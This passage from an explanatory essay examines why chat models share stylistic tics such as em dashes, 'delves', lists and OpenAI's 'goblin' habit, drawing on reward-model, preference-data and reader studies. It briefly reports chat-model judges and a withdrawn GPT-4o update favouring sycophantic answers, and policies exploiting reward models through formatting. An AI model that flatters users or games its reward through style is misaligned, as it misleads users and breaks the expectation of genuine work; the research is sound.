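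Jargon is different because the reward models were nearly indifferent to it, favouring it in 47.5% of pairs, while people favoured it in 20.9%. Training on these scores probably won't make a policy more technical, but it won't discourage jargon that people dislike either. The reward models' choices also had little to do with people's. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, and the paper reports that the reward models and people disagreed on more than half.

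The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. These were short questions, each judged once, so the result doesn't show whether people would still want bullet points if they read them all day. But it counts against treating lists as purely an accident of the reward.

The reward models favoured sycophantic answers no more than people did. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues used chat models as judges, those models picked the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers use chat models as a cheap substitute for human raters, so a bias like this can enter preference data even if no human rater has it.

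#### How far the lean goes back to the data

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its answer pairs. Annotators had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one had jargon.

The jargon figures fit well with the idea that reward models learn to favour features that happen to accompany good answers. In ordinary data, annotators slightly favoured answers with jargon, but people rejected jargon when the answers differed in little else. The technical answers in the ordinary data were probably often better in some other way, such as accuracy. The reward models' 47.5% lies between the two human figures, as it would if the models had attributed part of that advantage to the jargon.

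The training data explain the lean towards length less well. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlation between the feature and people's choices was about the same in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs. People picked the longer rewrite only a third of the time, so the sample offers no obvious reason for a reward model to favour length. Across the five features, the correlation with the choice averaged +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. That establishes a mismatch, but the paper found a clear lean in the training data that could have produced it for only two features, structure and jargon.

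Reward models also differ in whether they favour long or short answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school maths problems, each with a wrong answer and two right ones, one concise and one padded to more than twice the length. An older model did no better than chance when the right answer was concise, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the bias towards length, were more likely to pick the wrong answer when the right one was padded. All five also favoured a confident tone, and putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Reward models can therefore push one generation of chat models towards long answers and the next towards short ones, without either change reflecting what raters wanted.

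### A hundred pairs can be enough

Even a very small bias in the preference data can matter. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed all answers containing lists or bold type. They added a few pairs in which the answers differed only in that the preferred one had a list or bold type, and tested each resulting reward model on 200 new pairs of this kind. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the formatted answer scored higher.

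| Pairs added | Approximate number | Lists | Bold type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | 79.5% | – |

For lists, most of the increase came from the first hundred pairs. With 200 test pairs, each figure could be off by about seven points, so the later changes in that column may be partly noise, but the jump from 51% to 71.5% is far too large to be noise alone.

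The experiment made the bias easy to learn. The remaining 71,600 pairs had no lists, so none of them could contradict the new pairs, which had no other difference to learn from. Real preference data contain thousands of pairs with lists, and in many of them the response with the list is rejected. Rare words may be closer to the experiment. A name like Elara might appear in only a few dozen pairs, and if the stories containing it happened to be good, little else in the data would correct the reward model's score for it. Zhang and colleagues tested only formatting, so extending their result to words is a guess.

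They then trained chat models with the biased reward models. The first was a Llama 3 chat model that already used a lot of bold type and lists. It wrote five answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and they trained the chat model on those pairs with DPO. Extra bold pairs in the reward model's data led to more bold type in the answers. But every resulting model used more formatting than before, including the one trained with a reward model that had received no extra pairs, so the planted bias explains only part of the change.

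The effect was stronger when the reward model kept scoring new answers as the policy changed. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a Llama model that tended to use less formatting, with repeated rounds of DPO and with PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF. One round of DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as a single run on 60,000, and later rounds added more. Their explanation is that changing an answer's format is easier than improving its content, so a policy that keeps exploring will find the formats that score well.

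Two details of the set-up may also have contributed. PPO began with a much weaker KL penalty than DPO, 0.01 compared with 0.1. The repeated DPO replaced the reference model after each round, so the penalty limited only the change made in that round, not the total change from the original model.

### OpenAI's goblins

Companies rarely publish what their rewards favour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an exception, and it traces a tic in ChatGPT to one reward.

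After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and the company began looking into the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say how common the words were before the launch, and it didn't find the increases alarming at the time.

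The creatures became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in replies from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy replies were 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They had about 78 times as many mentions per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. In what it has published of the Nerdy instructions, OpenAI asks for playful language and enthusiasm for science but doesn't mention creatures. OpenAI reasoned that a fashion picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly.

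The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to go through answers that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. For the same task, they compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that had neither. One reward stood out. It was meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, and it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. (This is a share of datasets, not of answers, and OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were.)

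This could explain the goblins in Nerdy replies, but not those elsewhere, because the reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the instructions, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The absolute increase would have been far smaller without the instructions, because the words were rarer there, but the similar proportional rise suggests that training had made the words more likely whether or not the instructions were present. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy replies to others.

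It also described how such a habit could feed itself, in five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model generates during training.
4. The company uses some of those answers as examples for SFT.
5. SFT makes the model still more likely to produce the word.

When OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the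 Nerdy personality.

The case is strong evidence that a reward can create a tic nobody intended, because the investigators had the training records and found a reward that favoured the words in the setting where they were most common. It also shows a habit spreading because the habit appeared in answers that scored well for another reason, their playfulness.

The case doesn't connect the tic to human taste. OpenAI's post never mentions human raters or explains what produced the Nerdy reward's scores. They could have come from a reward model trained on people's choices, or from a language model following written criteria. If they came from a language model following criteria, there was no slight preference among raters to amplify. The last two steps of the loop are also less certain than the first three. Goblins in the SFT data could have passed the habit on, but OpenAI doesn't report training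 a comparison model without them.

### Does the habit grow with each generation?

If every model learns partly from its predecessor's answers, tics might grow from one generation to the next. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They trained a model to show one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or a gushing mystical tone they called "bliss". Then they trained a fresh copy of the original model on that model's answers, another fresh copy on the first copy's answers, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model trained to show it.

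With SFT, traits mostly faded or stayed the same. Given enough data, bliss lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. Superstitious optimism did grow in some runs that began with 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. When the team repeated one of the runs in which it had grown ten times with new random seeds, the trait didn't grow in any of them. In a separate experiment, models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, and traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

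Preference training gave a different result. The winning answer in each pair came from the latest model and the losing answer from the original one, as though users always preferred the newest version. The traits reliably grew when each cycle of DPO continued from the previous cycle's model, sometimes until they could hardly become more extreme, but the growth mostly vanished when each cycle restarted from the original model.

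The formula for the ideal policy suggests why the starting point matters so much. If the reward stays the same and each round measures the KL penalty from the previous round's model, every round multiplies the odds of a feature by the same factor. In the earlier example, a slightly favoured feature went from 5% of answers to 12% after one round at β = 0.1. It would reach 48% after three rounds and 87% after five, but would stay at 12% if every round restarted from the original model.

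In one of the paper's samples, a verbal tic seems to have grown along with a trait. After DPO had amplified the trait of bliss, a model reassured a user with a series of short corrections, including "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Roe and colleagues didn't measure sentence patterns, so this is only an anecdote. The traits they studied were personalities and beliefs, which may not behave like single words, and their datasets were tiny by commercial standards. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a political bias did grow as GPT-2, a much older model, trained repeatedly on its own documents.

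These results count against the idea that copying alone makes tics grow. Copying could still make them last, since a trait that holds steady for 20 cycles can outlive the reward that created it. The increase in GPT-5.5 seems to need something more than copying, possibly selection. If a company keeps only its highest-scoring answers for SFT, and the score favours a certain word, the examples will contain that word more often than the model's ordinary answers do. The experiments by Roe and colleagues had no such step, and OpenAI doesn't say how it chose its examples.

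SFT also passes on a habit more easily when the model already has it. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 985 examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When asked for metaphors about time, the trained model did not reproduce the sandwich comparison and wrote about a river in 48% of its answers. It adopted a food metaphor only when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. But one example was enough to strengthen a metaphor the model already favoured, bringing its share to between 48 and 92% in tests on five topics.

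Training passed over the data up to 15 times, so the model may have seen the "one example" repeatedly. Still, the contrast helps explain the goblin loop. A stray goblin in the SFT data might have had no effect on a model that never used the word. Once reinforcement learning had made the word familiar, or once there were many such examples, SFT could have kept the word in use.

### Likeness across companies

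The loop can extend beyond one company, because developers also train on text that other companies' models wrote. A shared phrase doesn't show that one model learned from another, though similarities between companies' models are sometimes taken as a sign of this. In the Artificial Hivemind study, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases, but advertisers write like that too.

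For a broader measure, Jiang and colleagues pooled their 25 models' 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, those 50 came from about eight different models. If every model had its own distinct ideas, all 50 would have come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would have come from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight is closer to one than to 22, and nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 models that developed independently.

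We can also learn little about tics from these measurements. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to unrelated requests were hardly more similar when the same model wrote both (0.111) than when different models did (0.109). A model's style hardly affects the score unless the answers also share a topic. Two companies' models could share all their tics or none, and the score would not clearly show which.

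Jiang and colleagues don't settle what causes the similarity, because companies don't disclose their training data. They suggest shared data pipelines or contamination from synthetic data (text written by models). Contamination would fit their finding that OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's commercial Qwen models were unusually similar even to models from other families, since other developers may have trained on their answers. But GPT and Qwen would also show this pattern if they simply gave the most conventional answers. Fortier and colleagues argue that models could become similar without borrowing from each other, because base models already lean towards the same ideas.

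Models could also pick up habits from one another through preference data. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, chose the version with emojis in 86.75% of pairs that were otherwise identical. Human users' choices showed no such preference. A developer who used GPT-4's judgements as training labels might therefore have taught a model to favour emojis without training it on any of GPT-4's writing. However, a model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, didn't favour emojis, perhaps because the dataset's creators had asked GPT-4 to score specific qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The judges and reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied widely, choosing the version with emojis between 15% and 97% of the time.

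Fein and colleagues found that reward models also raise or lower an answer's score depending on how closely its style resembles that of specific language models. The effect was small on average, but the simple correction that worked for length did not fix it. If a developer's reward model favours text that resembles a rival model's, reinforcement learning will pull the developer's model towards the rival's style, even if none of the rival's text is in the training data. No one has yet shown this happening between commercial models.

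Differences between companies' models give a rough clue to where a tic came from. OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to its own reward, and something particular to Google's training probably produced Gemma's frequent use of the name Elara. Em dashes are harder to trace because models from many companies overuse them. Borrowed text, similar rewards or the same human source material could each have caused this overuse.

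## The case that people choose this style and tire of it through repetition

A stylistic habit can also become common because people like it. In July 2026 the OpenAI researcher known as roon argued that model prose is basically fine, and that it annoys people because they see so much of it. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued that "slop", the usual insult for machine-made text, refers to whatever has become common, which need not be bad.

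On this view, the raters chose well. Em dashes and "not X but Y" corrections are useful, and the journalist Max Read points out in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that five years ago people would probably have associated them with good prose. Someone reading their first email in this style might well admire it, but the people who complain have read hundreds of them.

If people choose this style and tire of it through repetition, they should pick AI text when they don't know who wrote it, and like it less the more of it they have read. Plenty of evidence supports the first prediction, but the evidence for the second is indirect.

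### What readers pick

Readers in blind tests often rate AI fiction above human fiction. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence had 964 readers rate eight stories, some of them written by AI. Three of the top four, including the favourite, were AI-written, according to the blog post *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*. In Farrell's (2026) *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, 20 people read two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia, and rated the AI stories slightly higher. Journalism students in China and Vietnam also found AI news articles a little more readable than human ones (5.55 against 5.43) and their headlines clearly more relevant (5.60 against 5.00), according to *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news*.

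The fiction tests are weak because they used so few texts. Lawrence's test had plenty of readers but only eight stories, too few to represent all human and AI fiction. Another test used a single story by Moravia, which isn't enough to represent even his own work.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used far more. Writers trained in creative writing and three chat models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the manner of 50 celebrated authors, and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages in pairs. These readers favoured the AI on writing quality, with an odds ratio of 1.82. That sounds like a landslide, but the figure divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so it corresponds to a split of only about 57 to 43. The readers also hardly agreed with one another.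 On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08. (Readers with training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages.)

The next part of the experiment counts against the idea that readers are choosing the tics. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, which removed most of its usual mannerisms. An AI detector flagged only 3% of the new passages, compared with 97% of the earlier AI ones. General readers now chose the AI passage over the human one about 70% of the time. Fine-tuning also taught the model each author's voice, and nobody compared the two kinds of AI passage directly, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the missing tics. Still, general readers seem to have liked AI prose at least as well without its usual style. They may have chosen the earlier passages for their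 clarity and tolerated the rest of the style.

#### Five pairs in the *New York Times*

The most debated comparison is a quiz that Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson published in the *New York Times* on 9 March 2026, as Tures recounts in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* Readers saw a passage by a famous author beside one by Claude Opus 4.5, which had been given the author's passage and told to write its own version in its own voice. A critical blog post, *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, lists the votes and reprints the passages. The last column below gives the number of "not X but Y" corrections in Claude's versions, including those spread over two sentences, such as "Ambiguity was not weakness. It was survival."

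| Source of the human passage | Share who preferred Claude's version | Corrections in Claude's version |
|---|---|---|
| *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 0 |
| *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 49% | 2 |
| *The Demon-Haunted World* | 65% | 2 |
| *Wolf Hall* | 44% | 1 |
| "The Fish" | 48% | 0 |

An average of 51% preferred Claude across the five pairs. The corrections don't seem to have put people off, since the version that won by the widest margin has two of them. Carl Sagan's own passage, from *The Demon-Haunted World*, opens with a similar construction ("not only compatible with spirituality").

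But someone who read all of Claude's versions in a row would have met the device five times in fewer than 350 words. One commenter on the blog post, who picked the human passage every time, complained that the five authors had different styles while Claude kept to one. A vote on a single pair doesn't measure repetition across passages.

#### Choosing what seems human

Read doubts that such quizzes measure taste. He suspects that people guess which passage a human wrote and then prefer that one. Since they often guess wrong, they can end up preferring the AI text.

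*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* offers some support for this. Participants compared human and AI texts and found the human one easier to read in only about 30% of pairs. They also tended to assume that the more readable text was human-written, though those who received feedback on their guesses partly unlearned this. If people prefer text they think is human, and think smooth writing is human, a blind test will overstate how much they like smoothness itself.

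In an experiment at Villanova University, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg gave each of 1,682 adults one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and told them who had written it. Some of the labels were deliberately false, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The AI stories still rated 6% higher on quality and 8% higher on engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Readers who believed the label had no need to guess the author, so wrong guesses can't easily explain the lead. Most readers probably did believe it, since about nine in ten people believed the labels in a separate experiment on political messages, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. The Villanova result has the same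 weakness as Lawrence's, though, because only three stories represent human writing.

### What changes when readers know

In the Villanova experiment, believing that a person wrote the story raised ratings by a further 3%, whoever had actually written it. Other researchers have found similar effects. In a series of experiments by Berg, Raj and Seamans with creative writing by ChatGPT, disclosing the AI's part lowered ratings of identical text by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. Meredith Martin and Wouter Haverals asked 556 people which of two texts better captured a given style, and sometimes swapped the authorship labels. Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (2025) reports that the swap changed people's choices and that a panel of language models showed the same bias.

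The penalty for disclosing AI authorship depends on what the text is for. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that disclosure made the writer seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable to its 261 participants, most of all in social and emotional messages. But in the experiment on political messages, the label did not significantly change how much the messages moved people's opinions. Authorship matters more in a condolence note, which is supposed to show that someone took trouble over it, than in a policy argument, which can persuade regardless of who wrote it.

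A tic can affect readers the way a label does in these experiments. Someone who has learned to associate em dashes with ChatGPT will see one in a colleague's message and conclude, without being told, that AI wrote it. In two follow-up experiments at Villanova, 905 people each read a human story and an AI story on the same theme and tried to pick out the human one. They chose correctly about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Familiarity with fiction didn't help, but experience with AI systems did.

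Repeated exposure could put readers off the style in two ways. They might get bored with a device they have seen too often, or they might learn to recognise it and think less of the text because a machine probably wrote it. Telling readers that a person wrote the message would help distinguish the two, since it should relieve those who object to machine writing but leave bored readers just as irritated. Read argues that readers value whatever style they associate with human authors, so they may come to prefer clumsier writing if clumsiness starts to look human. He expects that preference to shift again as models move away from their present generic style.

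### What people pick for themselves

People don't usually encounter a chat model's writing by reading a stranger's story. Most use a model to write something or answer a question, and they often choose its style in those cases too.

In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, then edited an AI version of it until they were satisfied. They preferred the AI version in 2,835 of 4,503 cases, or 63%. In just over half of those 2,835 cases, they said that it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Convenience can't explain much of this preference, since they had already written their own paragraph. Some of what they liked was their own editing, but the result suggests that at least some people wanted the AI's style.

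For answers to questions, the main evidence is Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. A model can gain votes there through style alone, so the site's operators also publish rankings with "style control". They add terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + … )

Here s is a model's underlying strength, and each d is the difference between the two answers in length or in one kind of formatting, such as headers, lists or bold type. Each γ measures how strongly votes are associated with that feature after accounting for the models' strengths. When the operators introduced the method in 2024, length had by far the largest effect, formatting had smaller ones, and some models moved several places in the ranking.

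Voters therefore lean towards longer and more heavily formatted answers, but the formula doesn't separate a preference for length from a preference for what the extra length contains. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the three judges compared rewrites of the same answer and chose the longer one only about a third of the time. Lambert suggests in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that long answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who are judging quickly, which would explain why hurried and careful voters disagree.

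Lambert's examples also suggest that length sways people less than it sways automatic judges. Many developers used preference training to raise their models' scores on leaderboards judged by language models, but saw no proportional gain on the Arena. Starling Beta, a small model from 2024, climbed ten places there after preference training made its answers longer, and Lambert thinks the added length was useful to voters. But Meta's Llama 3 chat models also did very well on the Arena, which he attributes to a livelier and more succinct style. Arena voters evidently reward more than one style, which makes it harder to argue that their taste alone led every company to the same one.

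### Liked now, unwanted later

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that sincere approval from users can lead to a product people reject. *Expanding on What We Missed With Sycophancy*, OpenAI's account of the flattering update it withdrew in April 2025, lists users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals that went into the update. A thumbs-up records a person's immediate reaction to one answer. Most people enjoy hearing that one of their ideas is good, but very few want an assistant that says so about every idea.

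Repetition explains only part of that failure. Praise tells the user nothing when every answer includes it. But unlike an em dash, flattery can also do harm in a single answer, by telling someone that a bad plan is a good one.

The protests of August 2025 are harder to explain if people tire of a model's manner through exposure. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users protested that it soon restored the older model for paying subscribers. The protesters were presumably among GPT-4o's most regular users, so they should have been the most tired of it. They were a self-selected group, and many missed GPT-4o more as a companion than for its prose style, but their attachment had survived months of use.

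The theory of typicality bias relies on people liking what they have met before, which is a problem for any simple version of the argument that they come to dislike a style through repetition. Both can be true if people's liking for a style rises at first and falls later, or if they welcome a familiar style from an assistant they chose but resent it in messages from colleagues. None of the blind comparisons can settle this, because none followed the same readers for more than a few texts.

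Book sales offer some evidence about longer exposure, since a book contains a lot of text in one style. Dan Holloway of the Alliance of Independent Authors reports that in Tuhin Chakrabarty's study of more than 14,000 self-published titles, the books with signs of AI generation sold less than those by human authors. Readers may have tired of the prose, or they may never have opened the books, if people who generate novels quickly put less work into the plot, the cover and the marketing.

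### Why no single choice registers repetition

The repetition view and the training view fit together better than their supporters tend to suggest. Suppose a reader gets 1 point of enjoyment from a phrase the first time she meets it, and 0.1 points less each time after that. The eleventh use gives her nothing, and every later one annoys her. After n uses, her total is

n − 0.05 n(n − 1)

The total peaks at 5.5 points after ten or eleven uses of the phrase, returns to zero after 21, and falls to −395 after 100. If she reads 100 answers, she would like to see the phrase in about ten of them.

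Now suppose that raters have the same taste but see the phrase as if for the first time in each comparison. Each comparison then shows an advantage of 1 point, and the reward model learns exactly that. If the points are on the scale of the Bradley–Terry scores and β is 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the phrase by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A phrase that appeared in 5% of answers before training then appears in 99.9% of them. The raters chose sincerely and the reward model learned their choices without error, but the reader dislikes the result.

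The form of the training objective is at fault, because the expected reward, Σ π(y) r(y), scores each answer without regard to how often the policy produces it or what the reader has already seen. If the first lighthouse story scores 1, so does the thousandth. The KL penalty discourages the policy from concentrating on a few answers, but it compares whole answers. A thousand stories that share only the sentence introducing a character named Elias count as a thousand different answers, so a policy can look varied by this measure and still repeat the name every time.

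Raters may favor a word that later becomes overused, even though they read model output for a living and should be the first to tire of it. They judge the answers of existing models, where the word may still be rare. By the time they are tired of it, the model that overuses it is already in use, and their irritation can only influence a later one. This would fit the history of "delves", which was far less common in GPT-4o-mini's abstracts than in ChatGPT-3.5's, although OpenAI could also have acted against the word directly.

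Even a rater who had grown tired of one company's model would have seen only part of the AI text that readers see. In Scientific American, a linguist compares a chatbot's manner to an idiolect, one person's particular way of speaking, and notes that a set of human essays contains many idiolects while a set of ChatGPT essays contains one. Models differ enough that Carnegie Mellon researchers could identify which one had written a text from its word choice with 97% accuracy, according to *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*. But only a handful of models are popular, and their prose also reaches people who never asked for it. In the blog post *LLM text makes human interactions less fun*, a remote worker who knows colleagues mostly through text complains that this text was the last place where their personalities showed. Each of those colleagues may have preferred the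 AI's wording for good reasons, as most participants did for their own opinions, but none of them had to read everybody else's messages.

### What each side has to concede

People who blame training can't infer from readers' dislike of a habit that raters were careless or that the reward model mispredicted their choices. Even a reward model that predicted every choice perfectly would lead to the same complaints.

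Defenders of the style also have to concede that popularity explains only part of the repetition. How often a reader meets a tic depends on how many answers she reads and what share of them contain it, and popularity accounts only for the number of answers. If models used the name Elias as rarely as novelists do, someone could read AI stories every evening for years and never notice it. AI prose would be no more tiring than the same quantity of human prose if its habits were as varied. Repetition can therefore explain why people dislike the excess, but not why the excess exists, and no blind comparison measured how often people want a phrase to appear.

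This explanation also doesn't cover every habit. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people comparing a single pair of answers rejected needless jargon about four times in five, so they can't have chosen it and then tired of it. Lists fit roon and Ball's explanation much better, since the same people preferred them nearly every time.

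## The case for other causes: source texts and training on checkable tasks

A model can have a writing habit that neither raters nor readers ever favoured. It may have picked up the habit from the text it learned from, or developed it while training on tasks where a program checks the answer and nobody judges the prose.

### Em dashes and old books

The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* that nobody would have noticed if models used em dashes only as often as people do, so he looks for a more specific source than English in general. As a clue to when the habit began, he reports that GPT-3.5 hardly used em dashes, while GPT-4o used about ten times as many.

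Goedecke tested the theory that chat models use many em dashes because of their raters' dialect. AI companies hire raters in countries with low wages and many fluent English speakers, such as Kenya and Nigeria in OpenAI's case. If writers there used many em dashes, raters might have preferred answers that did the same. But in a dataset of Nigerian English, he found that em dashes made up only 0.022% of words. A study of punctuation puts the rate in modern English generally at 0.25 to 0.275%, more than ten times higher.

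These figures remove the main reason for believing the theory, but they don't quite refute it. Goedecke didn't match the two sets of texts by genre, and em dash use varies a lot by genre. A rate of 0.022%, or 0.22 per 1,000 words, is still five times the highest rate Roongta and colleagues found in human emails, blog posts, tweets and workplace chat. Raters can also like em dashes in an answer even if they never type them.

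Goedecke attributes the models' use of dashes to old books in their training data. Use of the dash in English peaked around 1860, at about 0.35% of words. After ChatGPT's success, AI companies wanted more good prose to train on, and court filings show that Anthropic began scanning printed books in February 2024. He supposes that OpenAI did something similar, and that the scanned books were older on average than the pirated ones companies had used before.

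The size of the effect is a problem for this theory. The table compares the historical rates with measurements from *The Last Fingerprint*, which used essays that twelve models wrote on everyday topics.

| Text | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| English around 1860 | 3.5 |
| Recent English | 2.5 to 2.75 |
| Eight published essays by people | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 |
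| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 |
| Two Llama chat models | 0 |

A model trained only on books from 1860 would probably use about 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words. That is close to GPT-4o's rate, but GPT-4.1 used three times as many. Some old books have a much higher rate, such as *Moby-Dick*, in which Goedecke counts 1,728 em dashes, or roughly 8 per 1,000 words. But he asks why the rest of the models' prose doesn't read like *Moby-Dick* if they learned their punctuation from such books.

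He also admits that he doesn't know when OpenAI began scanning books, or whether the scanned books really were older. He mentions an interview clip in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the company added more em dashes because people liked them. If that is right, the source texts were at most a secondary cause of ChatGPT's em dashes.

*The Last Fingerprint* proposes Markdown as a different source of em dashes. Programmers and many websites use this notation to mark headings, lists and bold type in plain text. Markdown uses dashes and hyphens to separate things, and a model that has learned to divide text this way might use em dashes when it writes ordinary paragraphs. The study tested this by telling models to write flowing prose without any Markdown, with no mention of dashes. Headings and lists almost disappeared. Claude Opus 4.6's em dashes fell from 9.1 to 0.2 per 1,000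 words, while GPT-4.1's fell only to 9.1.

The paper concedes that its theory is hard to falsify, since either result could support it. If the dashes disappear with the formatting, the two seem to be linked, and if the dashes stay, they can be read as what is left of the formatting. The paper's better argument is based on the differences between companies. All twelve models probably learned from a lot of Markdown, yet their dash rates range from zero to 10.6, so something later in training must have a large effect.

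Changes between model versions suggest the same thing. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which compared articles by people and by ten models on 9,974 matched topics. Opus 5.5's overall word choice was 19% closer to the human articles than its predecessor Opus 5's, but 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns were still at least twice as common in its articles as in the human ones. Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) reports that the word choice of OpenAI's models moved further from human writing with GPT-6 Astra.

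Whatever first caused the em dashes, a company that removed them is more likely to have done so in later training than by finding new source texts without them, because later training is a much easier way to lower the rate. Optimisation can only spread a feature that the starting model sometimes produces, so the old books or the Markdown might explain why models use em dashes at all, while something else explains why they use so many.

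### The search for the source of "delves"

Juzek and Ward looked for texts that could explain why ChatGPT-3.5 overused the 21 words they had identified. They counted these words in abstracts from arXiv (a server for papers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computing), in a collection of mostly news, in PubMed and in Wikipedia. The table shows some of the results, in occurrences per million words.

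| Word | ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts | arXiv | News | PubMed | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| intricate | 163.0 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| underscores | 60.4 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| groundbreaking | 38.9 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| realm | 10.7 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| surpasses | 4.0 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

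ChatGPT-3.5 used 17 of the 21 words more often than they appeared in any of the four collections, usually by a wide margin. The exceptions were "surpasses", "surpassing" and "realm", which were more common on arXiv, and "boasts", which was more common in news. The model might just have carried those four words from one kind of writing into another. That can't explain "delves", which was rare in all four collections.

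Juzek and Ward then checked whether the words came from a regional variety of English. A popular theory is that "delve" is common in Nigerian English and reached ChatGPT through the people who worked on its training. Goedecke accepts this theory for "delve" but not for em dashes. However, Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, a set of comparable collections from different countries, and found no variety in which the words were especially common.

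That search could easily have missed a real difference. Most of the national collections contain only about a million words. If "delves" normally occurs once in two million words, a typical collection would contain it once or not at all. Even if Nigerians used it five times as often, their collection would contain only two or three occurrences on average, and about one such collection in twelve would have none. The regional theory also depends on the raters having come from places where the word is common, but about half of the early OpenAI raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

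#### What the searches can't rule out

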